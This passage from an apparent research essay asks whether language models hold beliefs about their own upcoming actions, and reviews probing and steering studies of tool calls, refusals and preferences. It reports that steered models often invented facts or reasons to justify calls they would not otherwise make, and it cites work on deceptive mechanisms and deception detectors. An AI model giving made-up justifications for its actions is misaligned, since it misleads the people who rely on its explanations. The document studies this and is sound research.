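The same problem affects probes for behaviour, so the best tests of accuracy are cases like the refused harmless requests, where the topic would lead to a different prediction. Occasional errors matter less for a belief about one's own action than for a belief about Paris, because a model might represent that it will search the web and then be unable to because the tool is down.

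Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing whether any particular belief is true. Suppose they train one probe for "I will search the web" and another for "I will answer from memory alone". If both score high on the same prompt, at least one is probably not detecting a belief about what the model will do. But coherence alone is not enough to identify the model's beliefs, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, because what most people believe may be just as consistent as what the model believes.

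Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement is harder to meet. The words associated with Cox and colleagues' directions differed between tasks, with "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social questions. If the probes had detected the belief "my answer is no", the directions should have been much the same for both. A researcher could test this by training a probe on one task and using it on another. Failure would not rule out a belief, because Herrmann and Levinstein require uniformity partly because it makes measurement easier. A model might represent its coming actions in a piecemeal way that no single probe could detect.

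The standard of use matters most for cognitivism. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model has to choose what someone should carry in the rain, and researchers push it towards treating "umbrellas keep people dry" as false. If it recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it is responding as someone who believed umbrellas don't keep people dry would. Similarly, if researchers push a model towards treating "I will search the web" as true, it should tell the user that it is about to look something up and put off any step that needs the result. If the push produced only the search, the state could be more like a signal to a muscle than a belief.

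Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against the four standards. Large models did well on accuracy and use, and moderately well on coherence. Training probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. The results were best for individual attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They conclude that models can have beliefs according to some philosophical accounts.

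These are beliefs about whether statements are true, and a system could have many of them without having any beliefs about what it will do next. Mendozza and Søgaard's evidence for use was that steering along the probe's direction reliably changed the model's behaviour. A judgement that a request is harmful would also pass that test, so the adapted standard needs a further condition.

### Disowning a word

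An experiment by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, comes closer to testing beliefs about the model's own output. It is not the experiment that Singh and colleagues criticised, in which models had to notice an injected concept. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said the word was an accident.

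Lindsey then added an activation pattern for "bread" at the tokens of the original sentence, before the reply. The model often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. He tested this on 50 pairs of sentences and words. A pattern for the substituted word had a larger effect than a pattern for some other word, so intervening alone can't explain the result. Adding the matching pattern after the reply, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have the same effect.

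The model's answer therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared. The model wasn't simply rereading the conversation and checking whether "bread" was a likely reply, since the visible text was the same with and without the added pattern. Lindsey suggests that it compared the word with a stored prediction, or "intention", of what it was going to say. People seem to do something similar when they call someone by the wrong name and immediately notice that they meant a different one.

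The experiment is good evidence that a model can answer a question about itself using something like a stored record of what it was going to say. That is part of what the adapted standard of use requires. But the record need not have the content "I will say 'bread'". If the model only had bread in mind while it read the sentence, it could later infer that it had probably meant to say the word. Lindsey made the patterns from activations at a point where the model was about to talk about the concept, so they may also include some readiness to say it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model relied on the concept or on the readiness to say it.

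The timing is also wrong for cognitivism, which requires the belief to come before the action, because the model gave its verdict after the word had appeared. The result fits strong cognitivism no better than it fits Sarah Paul's account, on which people infer what they will do from what they have decided. A model could store a trace of a decision and form a belief about it only when someone asks. Lindsey adds that these abilities are highly unreliable, that he used very few prompt formats, and that injecting concepts puts a model in a situation that never occurred in training.

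### Keeping the judgement and changing the instruction

In Cox and colleagues' experiment, the models' answers could hardly differ from their judgements. In a better design, researchers would ask the same questions but tell the model to answer truthfully on half the prompts and to give the opposite of the true answer on the other half.

| Model's judgement of the sentence | Told to answer truthfully | Told to give the opposite answer |
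|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | No |
| Implausible | No | Yes |

The effect on a probe is easy to calculate. Let J be 1 if the model judges the sentence plausible and −1 if it doesn't, and let A be 1 if it is going to answer "yes" and −1 if it is going to answer "no". Suppose the probe's average score depends on both:

s = jJ + aA.

Here j measures how strongly the probe responds to the judgement, and a measures how strongly it responds to the coming answer. When the model answers truthfully, A equals J, so the average score before "yes" exceeds the average before "no" by 2(a + j). When it gives the opposite answer, A equals −J and the difference is 2(a − j). Both halves are therefore needed to estimate a and j separately, since ordinary prompts give only their sum.

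For example, suppose the difference is 4 on the truthful half of the prompts and −3 on the other half. Adding these and dividing by 4 gives a = 0.25, and subtracting the second from the first and dividing by 4 gives j = 1.75. This probe responds mainly to the judgement, and it would usually predict the wrong answer on the other half of the prompts. If a probe responded only to the coming answer, the difference would be the same in both halves.

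Researchers should also train a new probe on both halves together, in case the model represents its upcoming answer in a direction that the first probe missed. As with the two switches, no weighted sum of the judgement and the instruction predicts the answer. So if a linear probe can predict the answer across both halves, the model has probably already combined the judgement with the instruction.

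The same approach works for refusals and doesn't require harmful requests. Researchers could tell a model to decline questions about birds and answer questions about fish, and then swap the two. They could also vary its required opening words, so that "I'm sorry" sometimes introduces an answer and a probe can't succeed by detecting the opening. For tool calls, Sun and colleagues have already run the same tasks under five instructions, from making tools mandatory to forbidding them, so researchers could train a probe on whether the model made a call instead of whether it needed one.

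A probe that passed these tests might still detect only "I have been told to decline". Prompts on which the model disobeys are the most useful for ruling this out, so the labels should record what the model did, not what it was told to do. Researchers could also change who will act by giving the model the same rules and the same question about birds, but telling it that another assistant will reply and that its own job is to translate the question into French. The question still calls for a refusal, but from the other assistant. If the probe's score stays high, the probe has not detected a belief about the model's own action. Lindsey leaves open how far models tie their internal states to the assistant character in particular, rather than to the user or anyone else in the conversation.

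Finally, researchers would have to distinguish a belief about the action from a signal that only causes it. They could steer the model along the probe's direction and observe what it does, then apply the same steering in a separate run and ask the model what it is about to do before it acts. If steering changed the action but not the forecast, that would be evidence that the state is not a belief. If steering changed the forecast but not the action, the state would be more like the employee's prediction that she will scold her boss. The test is imperfect because asking the question changes the prompt and may lead the model to form a belief it would not otherwise have had.

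## Testing whether the state rests on reasons for acting

A model could represent "I will search the web", and search because of that representation, but still only be forecasting, like the insomniac whose belief that he will lie awake keeps him awake. Marušić and Schwenkler hold that a practical belief and a theoretical one can have exactly the same content, as the two students' beliefs about the exam do, and differ only in what they rest on. A probe that reads only content therefore can't distinguish them. To find out what a belief rests on, researchers have to change its possible grounds one at a time and see whether the belief changes too.

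### Changing the payoff or the record

Maggie could believe that she will fall in the third round because her record makes a fall likely, or because the gambler's money makes falling worthwhile. She should give up a practical belief when he withdraws the offer, and a theoretical one when she learns that her opponent has broken a hand.

The same test could work for a model that can either search the web for the price of a train ticket or answer from memory. Researchers would write four versions of the prompt. In two, a search is worth a lot because the user is about to pay and needs the right amount. In the other two, it is worth little because the user is in a hurry and a rough figure will do. Each pair includes one prompt with a log in which the model searched on 10% of similar questions, and one with a log in which it searched on 90%. The table gives the probability of a search that a probe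 might output under three hypotheses. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Value of a search | Past searches in the log | Practical belief | Forecast from the log alone | Forecast from the log and the payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Low | 90% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| High | 10% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% |

If the state is a practical belief, raising the value of a search adds 60 points to the score and changing the log adds nothing. If it is a forecast from the log alone, the reverse is true. If it is a forecast from both the log and the value of a search, each change adds 40 points on average.

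The payoff should be something the model already seems to pursue, such as giving the user a correct answer, because points in an imaginary game may give it no reason to act. The log should record how often the model chose to search, not how often its searches worked. Marušić and Schwenkler think that someone who learns that an action will be difficult can respond by trying harder, but that she has to weaken her belief that she will do it if she learns that it is impossible. A log full of failed searches could therefore lower a practical belief as well as a forecast.

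Even a log of past choices can influence the next choice. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a language model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model, and the model being tested then changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer in view and 31.3% of the time with it hidden. So researchers should also count how often the model searches in each of the four cases. If the log raises the probe's score but not the number of searches, the state looks like a mistaken forecast. If the log raises both, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have treated its past choices as a reason to repeat them.

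### Forecasters also expect agents to follow payoffs

A payoff effect alone can't establish that a belief is practical. If the gambler doubles the bribe, he will think Maggie more likely to fall, but his belief about her is still only a forecast. If a forecaster also knew that the model's logs had no effect on what it did, he would ignore them, and his forecasts would match the practical belief in all four rows of the table. The test can therefore count against a practical belief, but it can't confirm one.

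Telling the model that another assistant will answer, as in the test with questions about birds, would narrow the gap. If the probe's score still rose as much with the payoff, the probe would probably be detecting a general expectation about what assistants do.

Researchers can also check whether the payoff influences the action through the state. According to Schwenkler, the reasons behind Maggie's belief must also be the reasons why she is going to fall. For the model, researchers could take the prompts where a search is worth a lot and replace the part of the activation along the probe's direction with its value from the matching low-value prompt. Suppose, again for illustration, that the model normally searches on 20% of the low-value prompts and 80% of the high-value ones, and that the replacement cuts the second figure to 35%. The share of the payoff's effect that depends on the state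 is then

(80 − 35) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.75.

If the state were only a forecast that had no influence on the model's behavior, the model would still search 80% of the time. But a state that represented only "the user needs the exact price" could also pass this test, so the test works only for a state that researchers already have reason to think is about the action.

A reflex could also pass the test. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a dog that whines as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden when let out. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical would help to decide between these explanations. They add that models trained to refuse vary widely in whether they reason about a request or respond to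 a trigger.

Similarly, a model might have learned to search whenever a prompt contains the word "exact". Researchers should express the same reason to search in many ways, and include prompts such as "don't bother with the exact price", which contain the word but give the model a reason not to search. Smith and colleagues recommend closely related prompts like these, but warn that interpreting them requires knowing how each prompt changes what the model believes.

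### A tool call decoded before the reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, one of the most direct studies of early decisions, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that reason in writing choose an action before they start reasoning. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B two sets of requests. The first, When2Call, includes requests that a tool can handle, requests the model should answer directly, requests that lack a necessary detail, and requests that none of the available tools can meet. They built the second from the BFCL benchmark by combining simple requests that match a tool with requests that match none.

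They let each model reason and respond, and labelled each run by whether the model called a tool. Then they trained linear probes at several layers and nine positions, from just before the reasoning to the first token after it. Tool calls could be decoded before any reasoning, as answers to yes-or-no questions often can. Before the first token of reasoning, the best probe had an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three. The scores fell noticeably about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same dip, but the early and final predictions agreed less often.

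Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects uncertainty introduced by the reasoning. It may instead occur because activations are harder to compare 5% of the way through the reasoning, where each sample falls on a different word. Just before the reasoning, the model has usually read the same closing markers whatever the request.

The agreement figure also adds little to the early probe's accuracy, because the final reading almost always matched what the model did. If an early reading agreed with the final one 80% of the time, it was also right about what the model did roughly 80% of the time. When the two readings differed, the model may have changed course or the early probe may have misread it.

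The paper reports no input-only baseline, and a good one might be very accurate. Some When2Call prompts come with an empty list of tools, so anyone who sees the prompt can predict that the model won't call one. In the BFCL set, the requests that match a tool and those that don't come from different parts of the benchmark, so a text classifier could probably learn to tell them apart. The accuracy that the probes add over such a baseline is therefore unknown and could be close to zero.

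These prompts don't separate the possible grounds either, because having a suitable tool available makes calling it both more worthwhile and more likely, and the researchers never varied one without the other. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains one probe for whether the model needs a tool and another for whether it calls one. The probe for the call had a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 at many layers and positions in nearly every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate probes are useful because needing a tool is a reason to call one, and a model can have that reason without acting on it, as Sun and colleagues found. But a probe for the call can't show whether the model called the tool for that reason.

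### Reasons for a choice that researchers induced

Esakkiraja and colleagues next steered the models along the difference between the average activation before a tool call and the average activation when no call followed. They tested each direction on 100 new requests. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the choice when the models reasoned first.

| Model and requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
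|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push of similar size along an unrelated direction, which separated true from false in logic questions, reversed no choices. This is good evidence that the original direction matters. It is weaker evidence that the state before the reasoning matters, because the researchers applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote, so the reversals could come from the push's effect during the reasoning. Consistent with this, the original push reversed only 18–29% of Qwen's choices when Qwen responded without reasoning.

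The paper's figures on reasoning length suggest that steering mostly changed choices that were already close. In all eight combinations of model, request set and direction, the unsteered model had reasoned for longer on average about the choices that flipped than about those that didn't, although in one combination the difference was tiny. For example, when the researchers induced calls in Qwen on When2Call, the flipped cases had originally taken 420 tokens of reasoning and the others 158.

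The steered models often gave reasons for their new choices. In one case, the user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", and the only tool could set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it treated the volume tool as a way to play the song and set the volume to 100. In another case, a user was looking for a salon in Pleasanton but hadn't named the state. Steering against tool calls led Qwen to treat the missing state as a problem and ask for more details instead of searching.

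Two language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into categories. Across both steered models and both request sets, the judges agreed on the category for 161 induced calls and 88 prevented calls. In 108 of the induced calls, the model had invented facts or wishes to support the call, and in 48 it had noticed an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds. In 61 of the prevented calls, the model hesitated at length or wavered between the options, and it relied mainly on inventions in only four.

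Invented reasons were common when steering made a model act, but not when steering stopped it. The choice of cases may partly explain this. The researchers induced tool calls only where the model had originally made none, often because no tool was suitable, and it is hard to justify an unsuitable call without inventing something. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered. And strong steering can damage reasoning. As Cox and colleagues steered harder, a larger share of the reasoning had both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow.

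These cases are a problem for applying Anscombe's test by asking a model "Why?" Qwen could give a reason for changing the volume, but it would not have changed it without the researchers' push. The push may have made the call seem worthwhile, in which case Qwen might really have acted on the reason it gave, even though the reason was bad. Or Qwen may have been set on calling the tool and produced a reason to fit. Researchers could test this by removing the reason, for instance by adding to the prompt that changing the volume doesn't start a song. If Qwen still called the tool and gave a new justification, its first one was probably not why it acted.

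*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that models can explain choices for which no reason existed beforehand. The researchers told a model to choose secretly from ten numbered options. Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, so no run contained a choice of its own. After the model named an option, its later preferences followed that option about 99% of the time, and its explanations did too. In a control, the researchers put a choice and the reason for it into the text in advance, and the model reported that reason. A model's explanation can therefore be accurate when it has a reason to report, but the fact that it gives an explanation doesn't show that it had a reason.

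### A decision or a leaning

If a probe can predict a tool call before the reasoning starts, the model may already have decided. Esakkiraja and colleagues accept this possibility, and it is consistent with cognitivism, because a practical belief need not come from conscious deliberation. The model also does a lot of computation while it processes the prompt.

But the early signal may only be a leaning that the later reasoning confirms. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) supports this interpretation. It finds that the instructions and tool descriptions surrounding a request create a default tendency to call a tool, which the request can suppress. A probe might then measure how much of this tendency remains, and even a strong tendency can leave unsettled whether the model will call the tool.

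*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines the same question for refusals. Across four families of reasoning models, probes predicted before any visible reasoning whether the model would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95. The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, and about 74% of the passages that looked like deliberation came when the outcome was already nearly fixed. So most of the visible deliberation probably had little influence on the outcome. Still, the probes' balanced accuracy was only about 88%, so the first fifth of the reasoning may settle some cases.

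Researchers could better tell a decision from a leaning by changing the model's reasons partway through. Suppose a probe predicts that a model will search for a ticket price, and researchers interrupt its reasoning to say that the user has already bought the ticket. A model that had decided to search in order to find the price should drop the plan. If it still searched, and now said it wanted to check the timetable, this would suggest that the leaning came first and the reasons were made to fit it. Researchers should also try irrelevant interruptions, since any interruption might disrupt the plan.

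Some steered models kept their original choice in a way that looks like resolve. When a user asked for the weather in Quintana Roo, steering Qwen against calling tools made its reasoning more than three times as long, with doubts about whether the tool accepted states as well as cities. Qwen still made the same call as before. It may have had a settled plan that survived these doubts, or the request may have made the right call so obvious that steering of that strength could not prevent it.

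### Experiments that change the incentives

A few experiments from 2025 or 2026 have varied payoffs or stated preferences, but none appears to have varied both the payoff and the record while decoding a model's decision.

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) told Gemma-2-9B to choose 1, 2 or 3 and earn that many points. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause it pain, and others that choosing 2 would give it pleasure. Probes distinguished the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, but they were scored on the same prompts used to fit them, and even a classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.741. Steering along the direction from pain to pleasure changed the preference for 2 over 3 only modestly, even at very high strengths. At the main site they tested, replacing the whole activation with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed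 nothing. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the choice depended on the state detected there.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had more success. They repeatedly asked models which of two tasks they would rather do, calculated a score for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict the score from the model's activations. When they added an instruction such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed with the model's choices, with a correlation of about 0.95. When a prompt gave Gemma-3-27B an evil persona, the probe began to score harmful tasks above harmless ones. A baseline trained on a text encoder's representation of the same conversations didn't show this reversal, so the wording alone is less likely to explain it.

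Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time when steered away from it and towards the alternative, and about 99% of the time when steered the other way. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B. The Gemma results are the best evidence so far that stated preferences can change a decoded state that also controls a choice. But the state seems to represent how attractive a task is, and Marušić and Schwenkler point out that someone can work out what it would be good to do without concluding that she will do it, as when a diner judges the fish to be the best dish and orders the soup. Gilg and colleagues may have found a possible basis for a practical belief rather than the belief itself.

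The experiment closest to the payoff half of the test uses simple games. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, had four models play 144 games once each as one of two players, with every payoff visible and no history. They measured the incentive for an action by its average advantage if the opponent was equally likely to make either move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, defecting earns 4 points if the other player cooperates and 2 if not, and cooperating earns 3 or 1. The incentive to defect is

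½[(4 − 3) + (2 − 1)] = 1 point.

Probes detected whether the incentive favoured the action that game theory recommends with an AUROC of 0.77–0.92, and predicted whether the model would choose that action with an AUROC of 0.79–0.87. They couldn't detect the opponent's incentive above chance. This is weak evidence against the idea that the models were forecasting how players in general respond to payoffs. Such a forecast would need both players' incentives, but these probes read only the last layer, and the models may have represented the opponent's incentive in an earlier layer.

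Ferraz and colleagues then checked whether the models' choices followed the internal signal even when it differed from the true incentive. Only the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B showed a reliable link. A one-standard-deviation increase in the signal was associated with choosing the recommended action about 5 percentage points more often. The base version showed no such link, although the two versions made the same choice in 555 of 576 cases. So models can respond to payoffs in almost the same way but differ in how closely their choices follow their internal representations of those payoffs.

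Steering along the incentive direction also shifted both versions' preferences towards the better action in all nine tested games where each player had one action that was better whatever the other did. The results for Llama were mixed, and the effect on the actions the models chose was inconclusive. The shift in preferences suggests that a represented payoff can influence what these two models prefer, but not that either believes it will act. Researchers could complete the test by adding a log of the model's earlier choices to the same games and probing for the coming choice while varying both the log and the payoffs.
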